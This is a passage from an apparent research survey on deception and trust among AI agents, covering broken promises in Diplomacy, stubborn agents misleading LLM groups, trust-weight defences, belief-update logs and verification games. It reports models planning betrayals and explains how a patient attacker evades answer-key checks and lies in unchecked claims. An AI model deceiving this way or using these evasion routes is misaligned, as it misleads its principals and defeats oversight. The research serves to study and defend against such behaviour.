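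These deviators cheated whenever they saw even a slight gain. Kramár and colleagues therefore tuned another deviator to wait until the gain was large and the others were too weak to retaliate. In the version with peace agreements, it played against six punishers, won 1.7 percent more often than they did, and kept 99.8 percent of its agreements. In games where it broke one, it did so at turn 82 on average, and those games lasted about 101 turns.

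Punishment made almost all communication truthful. But this agent is less credible than its 99.8 percent record suggests when it could gain a lot by lying and its victims could do little about it, because those are the only times it lies. It won 53 percent of the games in which it broke an agreement, compared with one in seven for an average player, although part of that difference must be because it was already in a strong position when it chose to break the agreement.

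A punisher also gives up some of its own chance of winning to hurt another player. An agent that lets others do the punishing would do better, so Kramár and colleagues conclude that a population of punishers isn't completely stable. They suggest playing repeated games against the same opponents, or adding a reputation system. Punishment also had an advantage in their game because everyone could see at once whether a player had kept its word, whereas in Christiano's example of exchanged favours, nobody could tell cheating from bad luck.

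Agreements in ordinary language are harder to police. In 2022, Meta presented Cicero, an AI system that negotiated with people in the full game of Diplomacy. Its developers said they had trained it to be "largely honest and helpful". *AI Deception* (2023) examined transcripts of Cicero's games and found that it planned deceptions in advance, broke deals, and betrayed allies when they were no longer useful to it.

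### Spotting a deceptive offer

Cicero has since become a tool for catching liars. It can estimate how well each player is likely to do after any combination of moves, and Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Should I Trust You?*, used these estimates to look for offers that seem too good to be true. For each proposal, they calculated three quantities:

- *Bait* is how much the listener would gain by accepting, if the proposer kept its word.
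- *Switch* is how much worse off the listener would be if it accepted and the proposer broke its word.
- *Edge* is how much the proposer would gain if the listener went along with the plan and the proposer did what suited it best.

A classifier combined these numbers with the wording of the message. Wongkamjan and colleagues tested it on 1,000 messages from games between people, who had marked 80 of their own messages as lies.

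| Method | Messages flagged | Share of flagged messages that were lies | Share of lies caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier using Cicero's estimates | 20 | 95% | 24% |
| Small language model judging directly | about 455 | 9.5% | 55% |

Of all the messages, 8 percent were lies, and a message the language model flagged was barely more likely to be a lie than one chosen at random. The model was an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, which is far weaker than the best models of 2026, so the result shows little about what language models can detect now.

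A flag from the classifier was strong evidence of a lie, but the absence of one gave little reassurance. Of the 980 messages it didn't flag, 61 (6.2 percent) were lies. A player who trusted every unflagged message would be only slightly safer than one who trusted everything. Two thirds of the missed lies contained no explicit proposal that the method could analyse. They included false excuses and professions of friendship, which may do as much damage as a false promise to move an army. On a larger set of games that included Cicero as a player, 73 percent of flagged messages were deceptive.

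Newer studies make the same comparison between promises and moves for general-purpose language models. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) had such models play the full game and tracked the promises each made as France over eight games. Kimi-K2 broke the largest share and Gemini-2.5-Flash the smallest. The promises the models broke most often were to support another player or join an attack. In another strategy game, *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) found that 44 percent of the intentions models announced didn't match their next move even without permission to lie, compared with 65 percent when they had permission.

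An agent that breaks its word may have lied, or it may have changed its mind after speaking. *When Agents Lie* (2026) tested for this by having models write a private plan before announcing anything. In the games where they broke their word most, the private plan already described the breach more than 90 percent of the time. Every model ranged from almost always keeping its commitments to almost always breaking them, depending on the game, so a good record in one game is weak evidence that a model will keep its word in another.

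## Language models that listen to one another

Diplomacy players expect their rivals to mislead them, but developers also put language models into groups that are meant to cooperate, for instance to plan a trip or to write and review software. In a common arrangement, each model first answers a question alone. Then, for several rounds, it reads the others' answers and reasoning and decides whether to change its own answer. The group can correct its members' mistakes this way, but it can also adopt a wrong answer that one member argues for.

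*Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with six agents, all running on Gemini 3 Flash. The agents had to choose a software tool that could send a text message and check the balance of a messaging account. All five honest agents initially picked SMS_v2, one of the five options. The researchers had told the sixth agent to defend a randomly chosen wrong answer, a tool called petFood, as its own view. It argued that the obvious name was a trap and that petFood was the messaging tool's internal name. The honest agent at the centre of the network, the only one the others could hear, switched to petFood after one round. The other four switched in the next round, and the group stayed with petFood for the rest of the ten rounds.

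### The Friedkin-Johnsen rule

In 1990, Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen proposed a rule for how opinions change in a group of people, and Abedini and colleagues use it to describe groups of language models. Each agent's next opinion mixes the belief it started with, its present opinion, and a weighted average of its neighbours' opinions:

$$b_i(t+1)=\gamma\,s_i+(1-\gamma)\Big[\alpha\,b_i(t)+(1-\alpha)\sum_j w_{ij}\,b_j(t)\Big]$$

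Here s_i is agent i's initial belief and b_i(t) is its opinion in round t. The number γ is the agent's attachment to its initial belief, and α is the share of the remaining weight that goes to its own last opinion. The trust weight w_ij is how much agent i listens to neighbour j, and each agent's trust weights add up to 1.

Bayesians like Alice and Bob wouldn't average independent reports. The averaging rule is meant to describe how agents behave, and experiments are needed to test whether it describes language models.

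Suppose that five ordinary agents start at 0 and a sixth, stubborn agent stays at 1, where the number is the probability an agent gives to some wrong answer. All six hear one another. The ordinary agents put no separate weight on their own last opinion (α = 0), and each gives a weight of 0.2 to each of the other five agents. The ordinary agents then always share the same opinion x, which changes by

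$$x_{t+1}=(1-\gamma)\,(0.2+0.8\,x_t)$$

If the ordinary agents have no attachment to their initial beliefs, they move to 0.2 in the first round, 0.36 in the second and 0.89 by the tenth, and they converge to 1. Each gives the stubborn agent only a fifth of its attention, but nothing pulls it back toward its initial belief. The other four also pass on what they have already absorbed from the stubborn agent.

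Attachment to the initial belief supplies a pull in the other direction. If w is the weight on the stubborn agent, the ordinary agents settle where

$$\frac{x}{1-x}=\frac{w\,(1-\gamma)}{\gamma}$$

| Attachment to initial belief | Weight on the stubborn agent | Where the ordinary agents end |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.17 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.15 |

An attachment of 0.5 protects the group well, but it would limit a stubborn agent's influence just as much if that agent were the only one with the right answer. Cutting the weight on one agent avoids this drawback if somebody knows which agent to choose. Enlarging the group also protects it. With 50 ordinary agents and equal weights, each gives the stubborn agent a weight of 0.02, and the group again ends at 0.15, but this means paying to run 45 more agents.

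The shape of the network also affects how much influence a stubborn agent has. In a star, one central agent exchanges messages with all the others, who can't hear each other. With an attachment of 0.1, a stubborn agent at the centre brings the other five to 0.90, because they hear no one else. A stubborn agent at the edge brings the other five to an average of 0.47, because it can reach four of them only through the ordinary agent at the centre.

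### How closely language models follow the rule

Abedini and colleagues ran groups of four to eight agents on six models: Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 mini, GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen3-235B, MiniMax-M2.5 and Ministral-3-14B. The groups discussed 100 commonsense questions and 100 questions about choosing software tools, each with five possible answers. In every round, each agent stated a probability for each answer. The researchers later fitted the rule to these probabilities by searching for the values of γ, α and the trust weights that matched them best. The agents did not use the rule to calculate anything themselves.

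The rule accounted for 85 to 98 percent of the variation in the agents' opinions, depending on the model and the set of questions. When the researchers fitted it only to rounds up to the seventh and used it to predict the last three, it accounted for 77 to 97 percent. The fit was worst for Ministral-3-14B, the smallest model.

These figures probably overstate how well the rule fits. Opinions usually settle in fewer than ten rounds, so the last three rounds are easy to predict. The prompts also specified how far the agents should move. For example, "highly agreeable" agents were instructed to shift their beliefs by 70 to 80 percent whenever a peer gave any reasoning, and the least agreeable ones to keep their numbers the same in nearly every round. A model that follows such instructions will look like a weighted average even if it would have behaved differently without them.

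The researchers also counted the honest agents that started with the right answer and ended with a wrong one, using only questions that all of them got right when there was no stubborn agent. In groups of six, the stubborn agent misled 65 percent of the honest agents when it was at the centre of a star, 33 percent in a fully connected group, and 24 percent when it was at the edge of a star, which is the order that the rule predicts.

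Another of the rule's predictions, that more agreeable agents are always easier to mislead, failed for two of the models. It held for Gemini 3 Flash. In fully connected groups, the stubborn agent misled about 93 percent of that model's highly agreeable agents and 40 percent of its moderately agreeable ones. The order was reversed for GPT-5 mini, at about 3 and 16 percent, and for GPT-OSS-120B, at about 5 and 14 percent.

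A likely reason is that an agreeable agent also listens to its four honest peers, and the instructions told it to shift further when several peers agreed. Such an agent follows the majority rather than taking a weighted average, and it is safe as long as most of its peers are honest and start with the right answer. Highly agreeable GPT-OSS-120B agents gave in at least 90 percent of the time in a star network with the stubborn agent at the centre, where the others had no majority to follow.

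### Lowering the weight on bad answerers

To get the other agents to put less weight on the stubborn one, Abedini and colleagues gave the system an owner who sometimes asks questions with known answers. The owner checks the answer each agent gives before it hears the others, and labels the agent's messages with a trust weight between 0 and 1. The other agents are prompted to rank their peers by these weights and follow the highest-ranked ones rather than the majority.

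In the *warm-up* version, the owner asks ten such questions at the start, sets each agent's weight to the square of its accuracy, and never changes it. An agent that gets eight out of ten right has a weight of 0.64. In the version with *continuing checks*, every agent starts with a weight of 0.5, and the owner updates the weights on a random fifth of the questions so that no agent can predict the next check. A third version combines the two.

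The table shows the percentage of honest agents the attacker misled. The patient attacker answers the warm-up questions correctly, then starts misleading the others.

| Model | No defence | Continuing checks | Warm-up only | Warm-up only, patient attacker | Both, patient attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 49 | 35 | 21 | 78 | 36 |
| Qwen3-235B | 22 | 5 | 3 | 61 | 8 |
| GPT-5 mini | 19 | 2 | 2 | 83 | 35 |
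| GPT-OSS-120B | 9 | 2 | 2 | 95 | 15 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 10 | 16 | 5 | 46 | 17 |

The warm-up worked well for every model against an attacker that lied from the start. Ongoing checks helped four of the five models and made MiniMax-M2.5 slightly worse. But a patient attacker that makes no mistakes in the warm-up gets a weight of 1, which ranks it above every honest agent that made one. Such an attacker misled 95 percent of the GPT-OSS-120B agents, which had been the hardest to mislead without a defence.

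Continuing checks repaired much of this damage, but slowly. Suppose an attacker starts with a weight of 1 and then answers every question wrongly. Under Abedini and colleagues' settings, with one check for every five questions, its weight drops to 0.42 after four checks (about 20 questions) and to zero after seven (about 35). Even with these checks, the patient attacker misled more agents in three of the five models than the simpler attacker did with no defence.

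The defence also needs an owner that everybody trusts, although the researchers wanted to study open networks that have no such authority. The owner needs a supply of questions with known answers that look like all the other questions. Abedini and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might care only about particular decisions that the test questions don't cover. An attacker might also get around the defence more easily, because the owner scores only an agent's first answer. It could answer correctly at first, argue for something else once the discussion starts, and keep its full weight.

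### One persuader or two

Agents often discuss questions that have no answer key. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) reports 4,400 simulations in which agents discussed policy on a small social network. The researchers took five networks of 18 to 42 accounts from records of who followed whom on Twitter. In each simulation, either one account argued for a statement throughout, or two accounts argued for and against it. The other accounts, the listeners, could post, comment, repost, like or do nothing. The researchers used 55 statements and four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro), and ran each combination twice, for ten rounds each time.

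After each round, they gave each listener seven possible answers, from strong disagreement to strong agreement, and measured its opinion from the probabilities that the model assigned to them, not from its posts. They averaged the answers, weighted by these probabilities, to get a number from 0 to 1.

With one persuader, 53 percent of GPT-4o listeners ended up in favour of the statement after moving at least 0.1 in that direction. With two opposing persuaders, 58 percent started near neutral and then swung back and forth, about three times the share with one persuader. The share that ended up against the statement rose from 4.5 percent with one persuader to 25.5 percent with two, partly because no listener started out opposed in the one-persuader set-up.

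One persuader moved the listeners' average opinion away from the model's answer when asked about the statement without context. Two opposed persuaders left the average close to that answer. This may be because, under the Friedkin-Johnsen rule, two stubborn agents with equal weights, one at 0 and one at 1, pull everyone else toward the middle, and the initial belief determines which side of the middle they settle on. Adding an opponent therefore doesn't make a group neutral, because the model's own inclination then has more influence on where the group ends up.

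The researchers also found that a single persuader was less effective in a dense network, where most accounts follow each other. In the four sparser networks, 69 to 83 percent of listeners moved toward the persuader, compared with 22 to 52 percent in the densest one. With two persuaders the pattern reversed, and more listeners moved toward the one supporting the statement in the densest network than in the sparser ones. But the researchers had set each listener's starting opinion according to how close it was to the persuader in the network. In the densest network, nearly every listener of a single persuader already agreed with it at the start and had less room to move, which may explain much of the result.

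The simulation recorded every message each listener received, so the researchers could separate a persuader's own posts from posts in which other listeners passed on its position. With two persuaders, a listener saw roughly 50 posts from each over the ten rounds. Depending on the model, the supporter's posts were associated with a total shift of 0.16 to 0.26 in its direction, and the opponent's with a shift of 0.22 to 0.32 in the other. Posts in which peers passed on the opponent's position added another 0.015 to 0.053. For the supporter, such posts had a statistically clear effect in only two of the four models. So agents can spread a persuader's position without being told to persuade anyone, and an observer who watches only the persuaders will miss this.

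These are correlations, and one is puzzling. With a single persuader, most listeners in the sparser networks moved toward its position, but the number of its posts they saw barely predicted how far they moved in the next round.

### Judging peers by their record

Abedini and colleagues' trust weights come from an owner with an answer key. *Epistemic Context Learning* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) looked at whether a model can work out for itself which peers to trust.

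The researchers first tested whether models use their peers' track records at all. A model saw five past questions with the answers of two peers, one of which had always been right and the other always wrong. It then got a new question with both peers' answers, and sometimes their reasoning. They trained the model by rewarding correct final answers. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen 2.5-3B, a small model, on mathematics problems.

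| The two peers on the new question | Peers show only answers | Peers also show reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Each performs as its record suggests | 73.0% | 86.5% |
| The reliable peer is wrong and the unreliable one is right | 62.2% | 81.1% |
| Both are wrong | 5.4% | 48.7% |

When the peers swapped roles, the model's accuracy barely fell if it could read their reasoning. A model that relied on the peers' track records would have followed the peer that was now wrong. This model mostly ignored those records and judged the explanations instead.

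It wasn't a good judge of them either. When both peers were wrong, its accuracy fell from 86.5 to 48.7 percent, whereas the same model trained to answer without peers got 64.9 percent right. Researchers call this tendency to adopt other agents' answers *conformity*. Llama 3.2-3B showed a similar pattern, and so did both models on programming problems. (The percentages in the table all fit a test of just 37 questions, so they are rough.)

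Zhou and colleagues' remedy, Epistemic Context Learning, splits the task into two steps. The model first sees only the past questions and answers, and either summarizes how reliable each peer is or names the most reliable one. It then gets the new question, the peers' new answers and its own notes, but not the past questions and answers. Because the model writes its notes before it sees the new answers, a confident explanation can't affect its notes on who is reliable.

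In training, the model earns one reward for naming the right peer and another for a correct final answer. The two steps had to be separate. When the researchers gave both rewards to a model that saw everything at once, its accuracy on the mathematics problems fell from 73.0 to 62.2 percent, because it learned to guess the reliable peer from the new answers. With separate steps, accuracy rose from 73.0 to 81.1 percent when the peers showed only answers, and from 86.5 to 100 percent when they showed their reasoning. A perfect score was possible because one peer was always right, so the model only had to identify and copy it.

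The main tests used four peers and harder questions. Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen 3 4B and 8B to follow the two steps, and had Qwen 3 30B, DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro follow them without training. In one version, three of the peers deliberately made small errors that led to wrong answers, while the fourth was always right. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on graduate-level science questions rose from 90 to 100 percent when it judged the record first. On questions from many academic subjects, Qwen 3 4B reached 86 percent, while the much larger Qwen 3 30B reached 76 percent when it saw the same peers but no record.

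When the peers were ordinary models trying to answer correctly, the gains were smaller and less consistent. On the science questions, GPT-5-mini rose from 85.0 to 92.5 percent, but Gemini 3 Flash fell from 92.5 to 85.0 percent. Its strongest peer was another copy of Gemini 3 Flash, which presumably knew little that it didn't. The science test had only 40 questions, so each answer changed the score by 2.5 percentage points.

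In Zhou and colleagues' printed example, the record includes each peer's answers but not which ones were correct. The model has to judge its peers by what it already knows, much as Mr C judged Mr N, so a model that needs help with a subject is poorly placed to tell which of its peers understands it. GPT-5-mini picked out the reliable peer 99 percent of the time on the general academic questions. Qwen 3 8B did so only about 40 percent of the time on the science questions, where a random guess would be right 25 percent of the time.

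### When a trusted peer misleads

A model that has learned to trust a peer will also accept that peer's wrong answers. Zhou and colleagues tested this by making the peer with the best record give a wrong answer. The table shows accuracy on the general academic questions when three of the four peers had previously been deceptive and the peers showed only their answers.

| Model | Sees no record | Judges the record first | Judges the record first, but the trusted peer misleads |
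|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 4B | 70.0% | 85.6% | 62.2% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 71.1% | 77.8% | 66.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 83.3% | 92.2% | 52.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 84.4% | 85.6% | 81.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84.4% | 96.7% | 46.7% |

Gemini 3 Flash gained 12 points by using its peers' track records but lost 50 points when the peer it trusted began misleading it. On the science questions, in the version where it had to name the most reliable peer, its score fell from 97.5 to 35.0 percent. GPT-5-mini gained and lost very little, apparently because it kept checking answers itself.

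Zhou and colleagues treat the large drops as a sign that the method works, because the drops show that the models now rely on the record. They also acknowledge that a peer with a good record may later fail or come under an attacker's control. Whether a model should use the record depends on how often that happens. Assuming that a model without the record does equally well whichever peer is lying, Gemini 3 Flash does better with the record as long as its trusted peer misleads it on fewer than about one question in four. For DeepSeek V3.2, the limit is about 22 percent.

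Most peers would probably pass that test, including some dangerous ones. A peer that lied only when it had the most to gain, like the patient deviator in Diplomacy, could improve a model's average accuracy and still control the model's answer in the one case where it lied. As in the reputation models, a long record of honesty doesn't rule this out.

### Keeping a log of what changed a belief

If nobody can tell in advance which peer will mislead a group, its operators may still want to find out what changed its members' minds. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposed that agents log changes in their beliefs. For each belief that guides its actions, an agent would record how strong and how uncertain the belief is, the evidence for it, the reliability of the source, and a score for how open the belief is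 to manipulation. A *Cognitive Firewall* would then block any large change that has little evidence behind it and seems to exploit a vulnerable belief.

One example comes from the party game Werewolf, in which villagers try to vote out players who are secretly wolves. A wolf truthfully accuses its partner of being a wolf, and the villagers conclude that the accuser must be on their side. An agent that stores evidence and reliability separately could accept that the accused player was a wolf without trusting the accuser more.

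Another example is a seller who controls several agents in an online auction and has them bid and comment so that an item looks popular. Li and colleagues would multiply the group's influence on each agent by a number between 0 and 1, which falls if the agreeing agents seem to share a source, coordinate or offer little evidence. This discount might have helped in the petFood case, where some of the honest agents eventually gave the group's consensus as a reason for their answer. With a log of who had convinced whom, all six votes could have been traced back to one agent.

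Li and colleagues tested a prototype on 1,013 cases of deception involving text and images. It cut the share of unsafe responses from 68 to 8 percent and wrongly blocked 1 percent of harmless ones. In 400 attacks on agents that use software tools, it cut the share in which the attacker's tool got through from 6.5 percent to zero. Neither test involved agents persuading one another over several rounds. The results for the Werewolf example come from simulations in which Li and colleagues assumed how beliefs would change with and without the firewall, so they illustrate the proposal but do not test it.

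A log that relies on agents to notice and report their own changes of mind would also miss many of them. In the *Belief Cascades* simulations, listeners' measured opinions often changed a lot, but listeners said they had reversed their view in only 0.18 percent of their messages and that they had softened it in 12.4 percent. The persuaders' stated plans were also an imperfect guide to what they wrote, since only 73 percent of the persuasion techniques they planned to use appeared in their messages.

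An agent that has been fooled may also record a bad argument as good evidence. In the petFood case, where the agents wrote down their reasons in every round, one of the first to switch explained that the attacker had offered "a more structural interpretation" than the others, which reads like a sensible reason to update. Li and colleagues use a language model to turn messages into changes of belief, and that model could make the same mistake. An attacker who knows what the firewall checks for can invent evidence to satisfy it. A stricter firewall would stop more of these attempts, but it would also block an honest agent that has seen something important and can't prove it.

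Li and colleagues themselves raise several objections. The extra layer complicates the system and can add errors, and automatic filters sometimes block harmless speech, for example because it is in an unfamiliar dialect. If the log covers users, it lists the subjects on which each of them is easiest to manipulate, which is what a manipulator would want. It may also be hard to tell which change of belief caused a particular harm.

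Some of these problems don't arise if the system itself records which messages reached which agents, as the simulated social network did. Such a record doesn't depend on an agent's honesty or on how well it understands its own reasoning. It can show that everyone who favoured petFood had heard the idea, directly or indirectly, from the same agent, but not whether that agent was right. Someone would have had to look up what petFood does to check that.

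## Claims that can be checked at a cost

Many claims, like the one about petFood, can be checked with some effort. In 1981, economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom analysed the easiest case, in which a sender can effortlessly prove what it knows. It may stay silent, but it can't forge a proof. The receiver then learns everything the sender knows, even if the sender would rather hide it.

### Why silence gives a seller away

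Suppose a product's quality is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3 or 4. The seller knows the quality, and buyers pay what they expect it to be. If every seller stayed silent, the price would be 2.5, so a seller of quality 4 would earn more by proving it and charging 4. Buyers who know this will expect only 1, 2 or 3 from a silent seller and will pay 2. A seller of quality 3 then prefers to prove it, which lowers the price a silent seller gets to 1.5. A seller of quality 2 therefore proves it as well. Only a seller of quality 1 has no reason to prove it, so buyers can read silence as quality 1. Economists call this *unravelling*.

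A seller of quality 2 has no proof of quality 3 to show, so buyers can rely on proof without trusting sellers to be honest. A budget request without proof is different, because a department that needs little money can ask for a large budget in the same words as one that needs a lot.

### Where the chain breaks

Unravelling can stop early if proof is expensive. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) shows that complete unravelling becomes impossible only when some sellers would rather have buyers take them for the worst type than pay for proof. In this example, a seller of quality 2 keeps 2 − c after paying c for proof and gets 1 without proof if buyers assume the worst, so the threshold is c = 1.

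| Cost of proof | Sellers who stay silent | Price without proof |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 1, or 1 and 2 | 1 or 1.5 |
| 1.2 | 1 and 2, or 1 to 3 | 1.5 or 2 |
| 2.5 | all | 2.5 |

Two rows have two possible outcomes because buyers' expectations can be self-fulfilling. When proof costs 0.8 and buyers assume a silent seller has quality 1, a seller of quality 2 pays for proof and keeps 1.2. If buyers will instead pay a silent seller 1.5, the same seller stays silent, which makes 1.5 the right price.

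Ronald Dye pointed out in 1985 that a sender may also have no proof to show, and no way to prove that it has none. Let p be the share of sellers who have proof, F the share of those who hide it, and h the average quality they hide. Buyers should then pay a silent seller

$$\frac{(1-p)\times 2.5+p\,F\,h}{1-p+p\,F}$$

If half the sellers have proof, those with proof of quality 1 or 2 hide it, and the price for silence is (1.25 + 0.375)/0.75, or about 2.17. A seller of quality 2 gains slightly by hiding proof, because buyers can't tell this seller from those who have none. Buyers still pay the right price on average, but a seller of quality 4 who has no proof loses by getting only 2.17. Once more than two thirds of sellers have proof, the price for silence falls below 2, so sellers of quality 2 reveal their proof too.

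Naive buyers keep some sellers from disclosing their quality, even when proof is free and every seller has it. Suppose four buyers in five treat silence as uninformative and would pay 2.5, while the fifth works out which sellers stay silent and would pay 1.5. Sellers of quality 1 and 2 stay silent, because silence earns them 0.8 × 2.5 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 2.3 on average. Their products are worth only 1.5 on average, so in this case buyers overpay on average.

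People in the laboratory behave somewhat like this. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, ran a simple game in which senders could disclose or withhold private information. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to respond, and these expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers weren't sceptical enough of silence, at least without repeated feedback.

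People seem to find it easier to notice that they can gain by hiding bad news than to notice that someone else is hiding it. The senders weren't a cleverer group than the receivers. *Deceptively Framed Lotteries in Consumer Markets* (2025) points out that unravelling stayed incomplete in that game even when people switched roles. Its own experiment also found shrewd sellers and naive buyers, though it drew both from the same pool.

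### A second sender can make the first one quieter

A receiver who suspects that one sender is hiding something might consult another. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026), in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, studied when this helps. In their model, each sender may have evidence on a yes-or-no question. Senders can hide evidence but not fake it. Each wants the receiver's probability of "yes" to be either as high or as low as possible. The senders' evidence is independent given the true answer.

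A second sender doesn't change what the first one discloses if disclosing and hiding are both free. It tends to make the first disclose less if disclosing has a cost, such as lawyers' fees, and more if hiding has a cost, such as a possible fine.

To see why, suppose a sender wants the receiver to think a claim is probable, and has evidence only just worth the cost of disclosing. Disclosure has to raise the receiver's probability by enough to cover that cost, so the sender must believe the claim more strongly than the receiver would after silence. The sender expects independent evidence from a second source to move the receiver toward the sender's own belief, and so to raise the receiver's probability. Silence then does less damage, and the sender can save the money. If hiding evidence costs money instead, a sender who is only just willing to hide has worse evidence than the receiver would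 assume, so it expects a second source to lower the receiver's probability.

In one example, both answers are initially equally likely and each sender has evidence with probability 0.8. The evidence settles the question with probability 0.3, and otherwise it is right with probability 0.7. Disclosing it costs 0.36, measured in the same units as the receiver's probability.

Suppose a single sender wants the receiver to assign a high probability to a claim, and has favourable but inconclusive evidence. Disclosing it brings the receiver's probability to 0.7, which is worth 0.34 to the sender after subtracting the cost of disclosure. Silence would leave the probability at 0.307, so the sender discloses. Now add an opponent who wants a low probability and discloses only proof that the claim is false. The first sender expects silence to leave the probability at 0.341 on average, slightly better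 than 0.34, and stops disclosing. The opponent reasons the same way, so both disclose only conclusive evidence.

Adding a source with opposite interests, which people usually recommend as a way to get at the truth, slightly raises the receiver's expected squared error, from 0.186 to 0.190. Raising the cost to 0.38 can reverse this increase, because it allows an equilibrium in which the opponent gives up and the first sender discloses again.

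In this model, an extra sender always helps the receiver when penalties for hiding evidence outweigh the cost of disclosing it. (In 2015, US regulators fined Honda $70 million for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims over 11 years.) This result depends on the senders having independent evidence. If two opposed senders would hold exactly the same evidence, each discloses less than it would alone, even when messages are free.

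The second source can be the receiver's own investigation. Kartik and colleagues note that being able to investigate a question a little for free can leave a receiver worse off, because a sender for whom disclosure is costly will then disclose less.

### A game with a limited number of checks

Most real messages contain both checkable and uncheckable claims. *Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) uses a game called MixTalk to test how language models handle this mixture. The sender sees 12 or 24 facts, each scored from 0 to 4, and the receiver can check only half of these facts. The sender makes claims about as many facts as it likes, paying for each claim, and adds a short persuasive statement. The receiver may then pay for a few checks, some of them unreliable, before it estimates every fact. In the 12-fact games, it can make two to four checks.

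Three stories give the numbers a meaning.

| Setting | Examples of checkable facts | Examples of uncheckable facts |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | work authorization, coding test score | teamwork, job readiness |
| Insurance claims | coverage, completeness of medical records | medical necessity, urgency |
| Used cars | title status, service record | expected reliability, comfort |

Both models have information about which facts tend to occur together. For example, a car with a complete service record is more likely to be reliable, so checking one fact can also give the receiver evidence about another.

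The receiver's payoff is its accuracy minus a charge for checking:

$$(1-\text{error})-2\times\frac{\text{total cost of the checks made}}{5\times\text{number of checks allowed}}$$

The sender gains on some facts when the receiver gets the right answer, and on others when the receiver's estimate is high, whatever the truth. If a fully reliable check contradicts any of the sender's claims, the sender loses its whole reward for persuasion and the receiver gets the maximum score for accuracy. So if a lie about a checkable fact would raise the sender's reward from 0.50 to 0.55, it is worth the risk only when the chance of exposure is below about 9 percent.

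Five models played every role against one another, with 90 games for each pairing. All five are well behind the leading models of late 2026. The table shows how they did as senders in the 12-fact games. The middle columns give the share of facts a sender left out and how far its claims were from the truth, both weighted by importance.

| Sender | Left out | False claims about checkable facts | False claims about uncheckable facts | Payoff |
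|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.52 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.43 |

Lying about checkable facts did not clearly raise earnings. GPT-5-mini lied much less than Grok and earned the same. GPT-4.1-mini made no false claims and beat Gemini, which left out just as much and also lied. In the 24-fact games, receivers caught Kimi's lies more often, and Kimi fell behind Grok.

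Gemini also wrote the least convincing statements, scoring about 1 out of 5, while the other models scored nearly 4. The judge was Gemini, so the low score does not reflect a bias toward its own statements.

### What made a good receiver

The same games look quite different from the receiver's side.

| Receiver | Accuracy | Charge for checks | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
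| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 0.86 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.83 | 1.03 | −0.20 |

All five receivers were about equally accurate, so their payoffs differed almost entirely because of how much they spent on checks. GPT-4.1-mini would have earned more by guessing without any checks, unless its accuracy had then fallen sharply.

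Mahmud and colleagues conclude that better senders tend to be worse receivers. Kimi was the best sender and a poor receiver, and Gemini was the reverse. But GPT-4.1-mini was below average in both roles, and with it included, better senders were if anything slightly better receivers, though five models are too few to settle the question.

The best choice of model depended on the opponent. In the 12-fact games, Kimi as sender and Gemini as receiver were each the best reply to the other. In the 24-fact games, no pair was stable, because changing the receiver made a different sender the best choice, and that sender made another receiver the best choice.

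Receivers also doubted some true claims. Weighted by importance, GPT-5-mini doubted true claims on 22 percent of the facts, Kimi on 19 percent, Grok on 12 percent, Gemini on 11 percent and GPT-4.1-mini on 5 percent. About two fifths of what GPT-5-mini doubted was true. These figures count any estimate that differs from the claim, even by one point, so they include mild discounting as well as outright disbelief.

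However, the models lowered their estimates of omitted facts less than the unravelling argument implies. In the 24-fact games, Kimi, Gemini and GPT-4.1-mini estimated these facts at almost exactly their average value, as if the omission carried no information. This isn't necessarily a mistake, since claims cost money and a sender may leave out a fact just to avoid paying. But a sender could probably exploit it by leaving out bad news.

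To test how checking affects senders, Mahmud and colleagues replayed the match between Grok as sender and GPT-5-mini as receiver under two other sets of rules. With no checks and no charge for claims, Grok's false claims increased sharply, though some of the increase may have come from removing the charge rather than the checks. When the receiver automatically saw the truth about every fact the sender mentioned, Grok almost stopped fabricating and instead left out unfavourable facts. The receiver was most accurate with automatic checking and least accurate with no checks, when it also became more suspicious of true claims.

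### Copying the best receivers

Mahmud and colleagues then tried to improve Grok as a receiver without retraining it. For each game, they found the receiver that had earned the most against that sender, and kept only the games in which the sender had also done well. They calculated how often the winning receivers in those games checked each kind of claim and how much of their allowance they used. They put these figures in Grok's prompt, along with a spending limit 25 percent above the winners' average.

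| | 12 facts | 24 facts |
|---|---|---|
| Change in Grok's payoff | +0.8% | +6.5% |
| Change in its shortfall from the best receiver, against its worst opponent | −5.1% | −23.6% |
| Improvement in its spending on checks | 3.1% | 18.7% |

Grok gained mainly by checking less, which fits the pattern among the five receivers. But the senders in this test had already written their messages, so they could not adapt to Grok. A sender that learned which claims Grok usually leaves unchecked could lie in those.

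### Paying for checks and doubting warnings

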